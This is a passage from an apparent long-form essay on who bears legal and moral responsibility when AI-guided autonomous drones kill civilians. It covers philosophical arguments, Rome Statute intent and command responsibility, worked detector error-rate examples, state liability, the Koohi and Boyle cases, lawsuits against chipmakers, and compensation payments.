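| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if nobody had acted, so they have good reason to object. Policy G eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, so everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller compare soldiers who stay home to the first half and the enemy's civilians to the second. The civilians have no reason to prefer the old danger just because the soldiers gain more.

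The comparison works only if autonomous weapons make the civilians safer. Simpson and Müller require this, and also require the risk to be as low as the technology allows. The relevant risk is a civilian's total risk of being killed by the attacking force, so it depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Without error rates, outsiders cannot check whether Russian or Ukrainian drones make civilians safer, and there is no sign in the Somalia figures that AI-assisted targeting did so there. The most obvious cases Simpson and Müller offer are air combat, underwater warfare and nearly uninhabited land, where far fewer civilians are at risk than at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia.

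Simpson and Müller's account is still more convincing than Matthias's on the value of statistics. We blame a drug company if a side effect is more common than it should be, even if nobody could have predicted which patients would suffer it. Their example is an antimalarial drug that may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that standard, and the company may owe the patient compensation even if it does. Developers can likewise be at fault for fielding a detector with too high an error rate, although they cannot predict which bus it will misread.

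### What a commander controls

Himmelreich argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. In his view, people can be responsible because they are in command.

A commander deciding whether to launch a drone over a town can't determine which vehicle it will hit, but can prevent it from hitting any by not launching it. Choosing the search area, the hour and the confidence threshold gives the commander further control. In the earlier worked example, raising the threshold from the lowest setting to the highest reduced the drones that attacked a civilian vehicle from 60 in 100 to 1 in 100.

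A defender of Sparrow could reply that this makes the commander responsible for launching the drone but not for the killing. The difference matters if the drone does something nobody could have expected. A parent who decides to lend a teenager the car is not a murderer if the teenager deliberately runs someone over. But the reply is weaker when the harm is more predictable. If the commander knew that six in ten launches would end in an attack on a civilian vehicle, it would be odd to accept blame for the launch but not for the deaths.

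How much blame a commander deserves depends not only on control over the launch but also on what the commander knew or should have found out. Ignorance can therefore help commanders avoid blame. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders will use autonomous systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. An officer who expects "the software chose it" to be accepted as an excuse has less reason to ask how often the software is wrong.

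### Accepting the blame in advance

Someone could also close the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, but suggest a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing, such as a general or a minister, could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do, even with no other causal connection to what happens.

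This answers part of Sparrow's complaint, because an officer who agreed to the arrangement can hardly call it unfair. The family would know whom to confront, and the minister might think harder before signing. But agreement alone cannot make someone guilty of a killing they had no reason to expect, just as an innocent man who volunteers to serve a murderer's prison sentence is still innocent. Agreement can still create a duty to explain, resign or pay.

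In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that such acceptance is meaningful only if it is fair and the person treats the outcome as a judgment on their own moral character. Because the weapons are unpredictable, anyone who accepts responsibility is taking a "moral gambit", hoping the weapon will behave as planned but knowing it may not. They think people can justify this gamble for non-lethal weapons but not for lethal ones. In their view, the blank check therefore fails in the cases for which Champagne and Tonkens proposed it. Someone who accepts Simpson and Müller's argument about risk will be less troubled by the gamble, because commanders also gamble with lives whenever they fire artillery near a village.

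### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that there may be deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this is a special problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, call them deflationists and name Peter Königs as an example. On this view, existing institutions can deal with the remaining uncertainty. Societies already do this with accidents. Matthias himself describes a case in which a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is to blame, and everybody shares the cost.

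Tibebu and Shemtaga disagree. They set four conditions for a fair system of blame. People must bear responsibility only for what they helped cause, and only as far as they could foresee it. At least one agent must bear a meaningful share for every kind of outcome, and the shares must add up to the whole. They prove mathematically that no system that assigns blame to individuals can meet all four conditions if the machines are autonomous enough and humans and machines influence each other in a loop.

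The proof doesn't settle the matter for drones. A V2U without a radio has no such loop with its operators during the attack. More importantly, the requirement that the shares add up to the whole assumes that people must divide all the responsibility among themselves, which the deflationists deny. Their case is strongest for rare accidents. It is weaker for a weapon that an army uses thousands of times, because the army chose to take a risk that, unlike the risk of losing a Mars vehicle, falls on civilians and their families.

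### Intent and knowledge in criminal law

Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires "intent and knowledge" by default. Under the article, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The war crimes most relevant to drones are intentionally attacking civilians, intentionally attacking civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

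Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is ever enough. In 2007, judges at an early stage of the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga accepted that foreseeing a crime as a possible result and going ahead anyway could be enough. Other judges of the court rejected this reading in 2009, and later rulings have required something close to certainty. But Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", so some lawyers argue that particular crimes have a lower standard. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose statute had no equivalent of Article 30, accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

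The detector with the low threshold sends 60 drones in 100 into civilian vehicles. A commander who knows this and launches one drone takes a 60% risk of hitting a civilian vehicle. That is reckless, but the commander isn't nearly certain of hitting one. If the same commander launches 100 drones, it is practically certain that civilians will be hit, although nobody knows which ones. Under the stricter reading of Article 30, guilt might therefore depend on whether a court treats the launches as one attack or a hundred.

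A court can also infer intent from the choice of weapon. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995, reasoning in part that the rockets were too inaccurate at that range to hit a specific military target in a city. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a detector that is wrong most of the time, if the commander knew about its error rate.

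### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is also criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This rule looks promising for assigning blame when autonomous weapons are used, because it does not require the commander to have wanted the crime.

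Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why command responsibility may not work for autonomous weapons. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no guilty state of mind. The commander must also have had some warning of the crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Nobody can punish a machine, and if the weapon acts too fast or has lost its radio link, the commander may be unable to prevent the attack and may lack the effective control the doctrine requires. Human Rights Watch concludes that commanders would usually escape conviction, and that until something alerted them there would be an "accountability-free period" in which a weapon could kill repeatedly without anyone having a duty to stop it.

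The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by Gerald Mako, reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same doctrine. Mako argues that a commander who fields a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects in its targeting software can be liable for war crimes without a new treaty. The United States also maintains that existing law is sufficient. But Mako also writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, and he doesn't explain how a court could apply it without a human subordinate.

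The easiest solution is to treat the drone as a weapon rather than a subordinate. The people who launch it are then the attackers, and a court can ask directly what they intended and knew. Article 28 then applies to their superiors in the usual way, for instance to a general who knows that his crews are sending drones to attack gas stations and does nothing. Human Rights Watch considers the comparison with a weapon and replies that it makes no difference, since the operator still won't have foreseen the deaths.

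That reply is right about honest mistakes, but courts seldom convict people for them either. The US military punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike, although people had watched the car for hours and chosen it as the target. Human Rights Watch compares a drone that kills civilians with a soldier who commits a crime, and notes that a court can at least convict the soldier. The fairer comparison is with a soldier who shoots the wrong person by mistake, and courts often cannot convict that soldier of a war crime. Autonomy still removes a person who could be held accountable. Armies can discipline a careless soldier, and national courts can sometimes try one for negligence, but with an autonomous drone they have to look for carelessness earlier, in the testing or the decision to launch.

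Another dispute is how much warning a commander must have had to be guilty. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Article 28 with the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judgment on the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić. The tribunal's statute required that a commander "had reason to know" of crimes. The judges held that he must have had information available that put him on notice of them, and that negligence was not enough. They also held that knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough for guilt. "Should have known" in Article 28 is deliberately broader and can cover a commander who avoided finding out. But Malik and colleagues, who write mainly about cyber weapons, warn that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm. The time between the decision to use it and the attack also makes it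 easier for a commander to deny having known what it would do.

### Aiming at a gas station

If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is correct, there is hardly a responsibility gap, because the operators chose the gas station, even if the software then chose which propane tank to hit.

Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a crime whether or not the attack succeeds, so it would not matter that the drone hit a wall on the way. A court would have to establish that the gas station was not a military objective and that the operators knew this. For the three deaths, prosecutors would also have to show that the operators meant to kill people or knew that people would die in the ordinary course of events, which seems arguable given the target. If the operators believed that an army was refuelling there, the case would depend on whether they knew that the civilian harm would be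 clearly excessive.

Superiors who chose gas stations as test targets would share the blame, and so might the developers who trained the detector to find propane tanks, if they knew what it was for. Sparrow's excuses for programmers do not apply to them, because they had built the drone for this kind of attack. The practical obstacles are identifying and arresting the crew, as is usual in war crimes cases.

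### A well-tested drone misreads a bus

Suppose that developers test a detector on 3,000 buses and it mistakes none of them for a military truck. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a test like this would produce no mistakes only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. A commander sends drones along a military supply road when there is little civilian traffic. The drones pass about 200 buses without incident before one drone attacks a country bus with luggage piled on its roof.

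The commander neither meant to hit a bus nor expected to, so there is no intent under Article 30, and with odds this low recklessness is hard to argue. Command responsibility does not apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime and nothing had put the commander on notice. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller would agree that nobody is to blame, provided that the drones made civilians safer than the alternative and that nobody could feasibly have made them more reliable. On Sparrow's comparison with artillery, the commander would still have to answer for the decision to launch.

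Blame depends largely on whether the system was in fact well tested. If the 3,000 buses were all city buses photographed in good weather, the test is weak evidence of how the system will classify a country bus with suitcases on top. Developers who knew where the drones would fly should have included such buses, and leaving them out may be negligent. If they told the commander about the omission, the commander took over responsibility for the risk. The responsibility gap shrinks as investigators ask better questions, but it may not disappear, because even a careful test leaves something out and some omissions are reasonable.

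### The same drone after a recorded failure

The passengers' deaths are not in themselves strong evidence that the detector is worse than the developers thought. As with the antimalarial drug, one bad outcome isn't enough to establish the rate. If the detector misreads 1 bus in 1,000, there is an 18% chance of at least one error among the first 200 buses.

But developers can use the recording to decide what to test next. Suppose they see the luggage in the last frames, collect pictures of 100 buses loaded like that and find that the detector misreads 30 of them. The error rate for the average bus may still be low, but the commander now knows that it is very high for buses loaded this way. The table shows how this changes the risk if drones pass 20 such buses. Where a test found no errors, the figures are upper limits at 95% confidence.

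| What the commander knows | Error rate for buses with roof luggage | Chance of misreading at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test: 3,000 buses, none misread | Assumed to be up to 0.1% | Up to 2% |
| After the first death: 100 loaded buses tested, 30 misread | About 30% | Over 99.9% |
| After retraining: 50 loaded buses tested, none misread | Up to 6% | Up to 70% |
| After retraining: 3,000 loaded buses tested, none misread | Up to 0.1% | Up to 2% |

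A commander who reads the second result and sends the unchanged drones back to a road with many such buses has little defence. Matthias's conditions for blame hold, since the commander knows the relevant facts and could keep the drones on the ground. Simpson and Müller's excuse no longer applies, because the army could easily have avoided the risk. For the purposes of Article 30, hitting another bus is now close to certain, and the commander must also count the passengers when weighing the expected harm against the military advantage. If the drones will pass only one loaded bus, the risk is 30%, and a conviction would again depend on whether recklessness is enough.

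Human Rights Watch asks whether knowing about one robot's unlawful act puts a commander on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same model. For detectors with fixed weights, the answer should be every robot of that model, because each copy gives the same output for the same frame and so shares the same faults. One soldier's crime, by contrast, is weak evidence about the rest of his company. Human Rights Watch also asks whether a warning about one type of failure covers others, which is a harder question. Knowing that the detector misreads loaded buses gives some reason to worry about loaded farm trucks, but hardly any reason to expect the drone to miss its target in the wind.

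The warning also has to reach someone. If the recording stays with the manufacturer, the commander may truthfully say he never saw it, and the Blaškić standard would probably protect him. A "should have known" standard might not, if he had been told about a burnt bus on the road and never asked what hit it. The people to question would then be the officials who received the recording and didn't pass it on. An army that keeps no recordings can greatly prolong the period in which no one can be held accountable, so failing to record can itself be blameworthy.

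### Whether a retraining certificate excuses

Suppose instead that the army grounds the drones, the developers retrain the detector with pictures of loaded buses, and someone signs a certificate that the fault is corrected. The commander launches the new version, and it hits another loaded bus.

The certificate matters because it affects what the commander believed. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses a defendant who, because of it, lacked the required state of mind. A commander who honestly believed that the detector now recognised buses did not know that it would attack one. If the test is what the commander should have known, the belief must also be reasonable, which depends on the certificate's contents.

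Evidence that the new detector gets the recorded bus right is nearly worthless on its own, because the developers trained it on that bus. A test without errors on 50 other loaded buses is better, but the table shows that this result is still consistent with a 70% chance of hitting at least one bus out of 20. A test without errors on 3,000 would be a good reason to launch, as long as those buses resembled the ones on that road. The commander can ask how many buses were tested and where the pictures came from without understanding neural networks.

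A sound certificate works like Matthias's operating manual. If the commander stays within the conditions it describes and the detector still fails, the blame moves toward whoever tested it badly or certified more than the tests had shown. If the certificate covers only daytime and the commander launches at dusk, the blame stays with the commander. If the testing was honest and thorough and the commander followed the certificate, the strike on the second bus may be an accident, like the first. But the certificate also proves that the army knew its detector had trouble with buses, so nobody can later claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

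An army could also use each new version to restart the period in which no one is accountable. If a warning about version 5 does not count against version 6, the army can retrain after every death and truthfully say each time that the current version has never killed a civilian. A better rule would attach the warning to the way the army builds and tests its detectors. If versions 5 through 8 have each killed people in a way their certificates did not cover, the commander has reason to doubt the certificates as well.

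## What victims can claim and what they are paid

When an autonomous drone kills someone, the relatives may receive money even if no commander or programmer is guilty of a crime. Under international law, a state that commits an unlawful act owes *reparation*, which can include an apology as well as money. A civil court can order a government or a company to pay *damages*. A government can also give victims an *ex gratia payment* without admitting that it owes them anything.

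Suppose a drone hits a farm truck and kills the driver. His family can usually get reparation only if its own government presses a claim against the state that launched the drone. To win damages, the family needs a court willing to hear the case and enough evidence to persuade it. An ex gratia (voluntary) payment requires neither, but the family cannot force the army to make one.

### How a state can be liable when nobody is guilty

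A state must make reparation for any of its acts that break its international obligations. The armed forces are part of the state, so their acts count as its own even when soldiers disobey orders. Nobody needs to have had a guilty mind unless the rule that was broken requires one. Reisman's *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* quotes the classic statement of the duty to make reparation from the *Chorzów Factory* case of 1928, in which an international court held that a state must undo the effects of its unlawful act as fully as it can. The Hague Convention of 1907 and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions apply this duty to war.

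The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous drone's attacks are acts of the state that fielded it, whether lawyers compare the drone to a rifle or to a soldier. Landmines offer a partial precedent, since they also kill long after the last human decision. A claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines in its 1998–2000 war with Eritrea. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?*, the commission held Eritrea responsible even though nobody was watching over the mines. The award went to the Ethiopian state, which had brought the claim.

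It is harder to show that the attack broke a rule. Sending a drone to blow up an ordinary gas station breaks one, whatever the software then selects. But the attack may not have broken a rule if a well-tested drone misread a country bus, because humanitarian law requires precautions and doesn't guarantee that no civilian will die by mistake. If the developers tested the detector honestly and the commander followed the certificate, their state can argue that it broke no rule and owes the passengers' families nothing. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Hathaway and Squires, 2026) says that in many cases international law requires no payment, because states have to compensate only for unlawful acts. The responsibility gap can therefore reappear at the level of the state, although for a different reason.

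Even after an unlawful attack, the right to reparation traditionally belongs to the victims' state, which may give it up. In 2012 the International Court of Justice pointed to a century of peace settlements in which governments had waived reparations or accepted a lump sum. It found it difficult to see a binding rule that every victim must receive full compensation.

### Suing a foreign state

The same 2012 judgment upheld state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not try another country's government, even over atrocities its army committed in wartime. This rule prevents the families of the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia from suing the attacking state in most courts outside Ukraine.

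International courts are not much help either. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, and only if both have consented. Crootof found in 2016 that 72 of the 193 UN members had given general consent to its jurisdiction, and Russia was not one of them. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear the case because Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, almost four years before the strike.

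The families can sue Russia in Ukrainian courts. Ukraine's Supreme Court decided in April 2022 that Russia cannot use immunity to block claims for war damage, so a judge could order Russia to pay. But Russia will ignore the order, and courts in other countries generally protect a foreign state's property from seizure, especially its central bank's reserves.

### Iran Air 655 and the combat exception

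Victims can also sue the attacking state in its own courts, where foreign immunity doesn't apply. The most relevant case involves the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the partly automated Aegis air-defence system. On July 3, 1988, it shot down an Iranian passenger plane over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had just been fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Crootof writes that Aegis itself mislabeled the plane. The crew still made the final decision, authorising the missiles even though other data suggested that the plane was no threat.

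Relatives sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design, and lost on both claims. In *Koohi v. United States of America*, Reinhardt (1992), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the government's argument that judges should not review such events. He held that courts can decide claims for damages after military operations, even if the plaintiffs are enemy civilians. But nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act but excluded claims "arising out of combatant activities" in time of war. Reinhardt ruled that this exception also covered an undeclared war.

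He gave three reasons for the exception:

- Fear of lawsuits might make soldiers cautious when they need to be bold.
- War deliberately harms so many innocent people that it makes little sense to pay only the few whom negligence has harmed.
- Few Americans would want to punish servicemen for things they did to protect their own lives.

These reasons are weaker for an autonomous drone. The captain of the Vincennes had to decide in the middle of a fight, whereas developers have months to test a detector, and their caution does not slow down anyone under fire. The people who set the confidence threshold were also not protecting their own lives when they set it. The objection to singling out a few victims still applies, but it supports paying more victims as much as it supports paying none.

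A US court would probably bar the claim anyway. Reinhardt held that the exception depends on the kind of activity, not how well anyone carried it out, so it covers careless and even deliberate attacks on civilians. US courts also count activities "necessary to and in direct connection with actual hostilities" as combatant activities. Lawyers could argue that a programmer who trains a detector in an office is not engaged in combat, but the family's loss would still come from an attack.

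### Where courts have awarded money

Other countries' courts have been more willing to hear such claims. In 2007 Dutch aircraft bombed a housing complex during a battle at Chora, in Afghanistan, and killed at least 18 civilians. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ordered the Netherlands to compensate survivors because the state had not adequately shown that the complex was a military target. The state could not prove that anyone had fired from there, and some time had passed between the sighting of Taliban fighters and the attack. The court added that its decision implied nothing about criminal guilt.

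An army with autonomous drones might find this standard hard to meet. Its lawyers would have to show why the object the software chose was a military target, and some time always passes between a person's last look at the area and the attack. If the drone sent back no video and nobody recovered its computer, the lawyers might have no evidence. The court would then decide against whichever side, the state or the family, has the burden of proof.

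Britain has paid about £32 million for more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan. Most cases went through claims offices near the fighting, but those that reached British courts generally brought much larger payments. Courts martial over the same operations convicted British personnel of offences against local people only six times. German courts have rejected similar compensation claims because, in their view, humanitarian law gives individuals no right to compensation.

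### Crootof's proposal for war torts

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the person responsible has to pay but does not go to prison. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which accidentally injured many strangers and led courts to develop modern tort law. She proposes an international equivalent, *war torts*, which her 2016 article defines as serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state must pay, whether or not any individual is guilty.

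For autonomous weapons, Crootof wants *strict liability*, which means that the state pays for the harm however careful it was. The usual alternative is negligence, under which the state pays only if victims show that someone failed to take reasonable care. In the bus example, the passengers' families would get nothing under negligence if the testing was sound. Under strict liability they would be paid without having to prove anything about neural networks, and Crootof thinks such proof would be nearly impossible for them.

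Strict liability also affects how often an army uses the weapon. Suppose that even a carefully tested drone kills one civilian per 1,000 launches. An army that launches 2,000 a month, about as many as Russia reportedly launched of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, would kill about 24 civilians a year. It would owe nothing under negligence, even if it doubled its launches, but under strict liability doubling them would also double the compensation it owed.

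In a second article, *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful as well as unlawful attacks, so a family would no longer have to show that anyone broke a rule. *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* (2010) had already defended a similar approach based on *enterprise liability*, the principle that whoever runs a risky activity for their own benefit should bear the cost of its accidents. It suggested the US system of payments as a model for other states.

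Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that near-strict liability would probably disrupt the balance in the laws of war, which let armies cause some civilian harm because states would not otherwise accept any limits. If an army hid its trucks among apartment blocks, the other side would have to pay for civilians harmed when it attacked the trucks. Crootof would reduce a payment if the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk, but that doesn't solve this problem, because the residents did not choose to have the trucks there. A tribunal could instead make the defending army reimburse the attacker for part of the payment, and the victim's family would still be paid.

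Critics can also object that a fee for killing civilians would make the killing look acceptable. Crootof answers that tort law and criminal law already exist side by side. Someone who runs over a pedestrian on purpose can go to prison and also owe damages, and nobody thinks the damages made it legal. The worry is more serious for lawful attacks, because no criminal penalty would accompany the payment. But attackers can already kill those civilians lawfully without paying.

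Cost is less of an obstacle to compensation than it may seem. Hathaway and Squires estimate that more than 400,000 civilians died directly in the wars that the United States and its allies waged after September 11, 2001. Compensating for every one of those deaths, including those caused by its enemies, at the average rate of the Iran Air settlement described below would have cost Washington about $85 billion. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the wars cost the United States about $8 trillion overall, so compensation would have added around 1%.

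The hardest problem is getting states to agree. Crootof notes that many already pay victims voluntarily, and thinks they may object more to being accused of guilt than to the expense. The United States offered money to the Iran Air families soon after the attack but would not accept that it had committed a crime. This is only moderately encouraging, since governments may like voluntary payments because they can stop them. Crootof's article also reports that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few took effect.

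Crootof suggests several ways for the claims to be heard. A special tribunal could have jurisdiction only over autonomous weapons, which states might find less threatening than a general court. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares such a tribunal with claims commissions, victims' funds and domestic courts. Independent officials could sue on behalf of families who lack the money or knowledge to do it themselves. One country could start alone by passing a law that lets victims sue in its courts, though its relations with the states they sued would suffer.

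### Suing the makers

Companies have no sovereign immunity, so families may prefer to sue the drone's manufacturer. In the United States, however, military contractors have a defence that the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case, a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and the co-pilot drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers it knew of but the government did not.

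These conditions are hard to apply to a trained detector, because nobody specifies its seven million weights the way the government can specify the shape of a hatch. The government could instead specify a maximum error rate on a particular set of test images, and a company that met that limit would have a good defence. The defence would fail if the company had found that its detector misread buses with luggage on the roof and did not tell the government.

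But the company might not need this defence, because the court in *Koohi* did not work through the *Boyle* conditions. Reinhardt reasoned that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people the armed forces direct force against in combat, so the makers of Aegis were protected even if its design was bad. Under that reasoning, the company that hid the problem with buses might still win. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) treats such obstacles to civil claims against programmers and developers as part of the accountability gap, and calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

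None of this protects a company whose parts end up in an enemy's weapons. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Intel, Advanced Micro Devices, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They say the companies' chips guided Russian missiles and Iranian-made drones. They accuse the companies of "deliberate ignorance" about intermediaries who passed the chips to Russia and Iran (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukrainian citizens file five lawsuits against US chipmakers*).

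A federal court combined the five cases. The plaintiffs at first wanted to return to state court, but in February 2026 they changed their minds. The Texas Lawbook reports that their lawyer, Mikal Watts, cited new evidence that US officials had told three of the companies their practices broke export rules. At a hearing in May, the companies asked Judge Sidney Fitzwater to dismiss the case (Curriden, 2026).

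Their lawyers said it would be unprecedented to hold US manufacturers liable under Texas law for foreign military operations they had no part in. They also said the plaintiffs had not shown which chips were in which missile, or that any breach of export rules had helped Russia obtain them. According to Novyny.LIVE, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Dallas Morning News, they added that Russia could buy the parts legally before the 2022 restrictions.

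Fitzwater dismissed the claims on July 1 but let the plaintiffs refile (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*). They did, and in August the companies said the new version had the same defects (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says*). At a hearing on November 6, the judge asked what duty Texas law gave the companies to keep their parts out of Russian missiles, and he seemed to doubt there was one (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*). The suit was still pending then.

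The Zaporizhzhia families might have better evidence against Nvidia than these plaintiffs have against their defendants, although there is no report that they have sued. Nvidia has confirmed that two similar drones carried its computers. It started selling the Jetson Orin in March 2022, just after the United States tightened its export controls, so it would be hard to argue that Russia had stocked up legally beforehand. But the families would still have to show that the drone that killed their relatives carried an Nvidia module, and investigators may not have found one in the wreck. More importantly, they would face Fitzwater's question of whether the seller owed them a duty, and a seller does not usually owe one to strangers whom a distant buyer decides to attack.

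Another group of Ukrainians sued the networking company Ubiquiti in New York in August 2026. They claim its long-range wireless equipment was a key part of Russia's drone campaign, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, writes in *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* that more such suits may follow. A win would do little for victims of drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which carry no radio and so need no network.

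### What Ukraine's claims bodies offer

The families' best legal route is probably the Register of Damage for Ukraine. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly called for an international register of the damage from Russia's invasion, and the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, set one up in The Hague the following year. It accepts claims for harm in Ukraine since February 24, 2022, including the death of a close relative. By December 2025 it had received more than 80,000 claims of all kinds.

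Whether a drone was autonomous hardly affects a family's claim over a death, which helps the relatives. They have to show that the person died and that a Russian attack was the cause. They don't have to prove whether an operator or the software chose the propane tank, or which wreck the recovered code came from. The General Assembly also treats the invasion itself as unlawful, so a family may have a valid claim even if the strike was aimed at a lawful target.

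But the Register only records claims. A separate International Claims Commission for Ukraine is meant to decide them. On December 16, 2025, the European Union and 35 states signed a convention to set it up. The Commission can start deciding how much claimants, such as a family in Zaporizhzhia, are owed only after 25 of the signatories have ratified the convention and there is enough money for its running costs.

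The convention also leaves open where the money for awards will come from. Russia has not agreed to pay. The obvious source is its frozen central-bank reserves, of which about €210 billion is in the European Union, but governments disagree about whether they may take them. Even all the reserves would not be enough, since the World Bank put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion as of the end of 2024.

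The commission that handled claims from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait had the same problem of scale. It gave priority to individuals and offered a fixed $2,500 for a death or serious injury, up to $10,000 per family, with more for those who could document larger losses. It paid out $52.4 billion but did not finish until 2022. It could pay because the UN Security Council took a share of Iraq's oil revenue, a kind of measure that Russia can veto.

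Crootof's 2023 article criticises bodies of this kind because they help specific, politically popular groups of victims. The family of a Russian civilian killed by a Ukrainian drone in Russia cannot file a claim with the Register, and neither can a Somali family after a US airstrike.

### What governments have paid

The largest well-documented payment in a case like these followed the Iran Air attack. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the United States said in its pleading that it had immediately announced it would compensate the families. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, or about $213,000 for each of the 290 dead. It never admitted fault. The families who had lost in *Koohi* four years earlier got money through diplomacy, and only because a government had taken up their case.

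Civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan received far less. Crootof cites about $32 million in US payments to the injured and to relatives of the dead between 2001 and spring 2007. In Iraq, the usual limit for a death was $2,500. Commanders made these payments partly to keep the local population from turning against them. NATO forces in Afghanistan sometimes gave food or goats instead of money.

US forces have paid much more for deaths outside combat. In 1998 a Marine jet on a training flight cut a ski lift cable at Cavalese in Italy and killed 20 people. Their families received about $1.9 million per victim, about 760 times the limit in Iraq. The United States paid three quarters of this under a NATO agreement.

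| Event | Amount | Average or recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | $61.8 million | About $213,000 per death |
| Cavalese, Italy, 1998 | About $38 million | About $1.9 million per death |
| US payments in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2001–2007 | About $32 million | Usually up to $2,500 per death in Iraq |
| British payments in Iraq and Afghanistan | £32 million | About £4,800 per case, including detention |
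| Dutch payment after the Hawija airstrike, 2015 | €4.4 million | Projects for the town, nothing to individuals |

In the Hawija attack, Dutch jets bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in northern Iraq, and a second explosion devastated the surrounding area. At least 85 civilians died. The Dutch government offered its €4.4 million only after journalists uncovered its role in 2019. Survivors were still seeking individual compensation in court after the government apologised in April 2025.

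The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021, killed an aid worker and nine others, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted that the attack was a mistake. In October it said it had offered the relatives condolence payments and help with leaving Afghanistan, but it did not announce the amount.

Since 2020, Congress has let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on ex gratia payments to civilians harmed by US or allied operations. One condition is that the local commander considers the recipient friendly to the United States. The Pentagon made no payments in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, although survivors of strikes it had acknowledged kept asking for them. Unless the 2021 payment went to the Kabul families, they got nothing from this fund in the first sixteen months after the strike. The Pentagon never acknowledged the harm alleged in other claims, including one it rejected over the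 strike in Barisha, Syria.

The Pentagon promised in 2022 to respond better to civilian harm and later opened a centre for protecting civilians. The second Trump administration closed the centre.

### What a civilian death costs an army

A payment rule discourages careless attacks only if the army expects to pay. If an army pays $10,000 after one death in ten, it pays an average of $1,000 per death.

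The Pentagon confirmed that its operations had killed 23 civilians in 2020 and 12 in 2021, when the US fund was new, and it made one payment. This gives a rough estimate of 1 in 35, or 3%, for the chance of payment per death. The real figure may be higher, because payments can come years later, or lower, because outside groups usually count more deaths than the Pentagon confirms. The table combines this estimate with the amounts above and compares the result with the original price of a Molniya, about $300.

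| Payment per death | Chance of payment | Expected cost per death | Equivalent in $300 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| $213,000 (Iran Air average) | Certain | $213,000 | 710 |
| $213,000 | 1 in 35 | About $6,100 | 20 |
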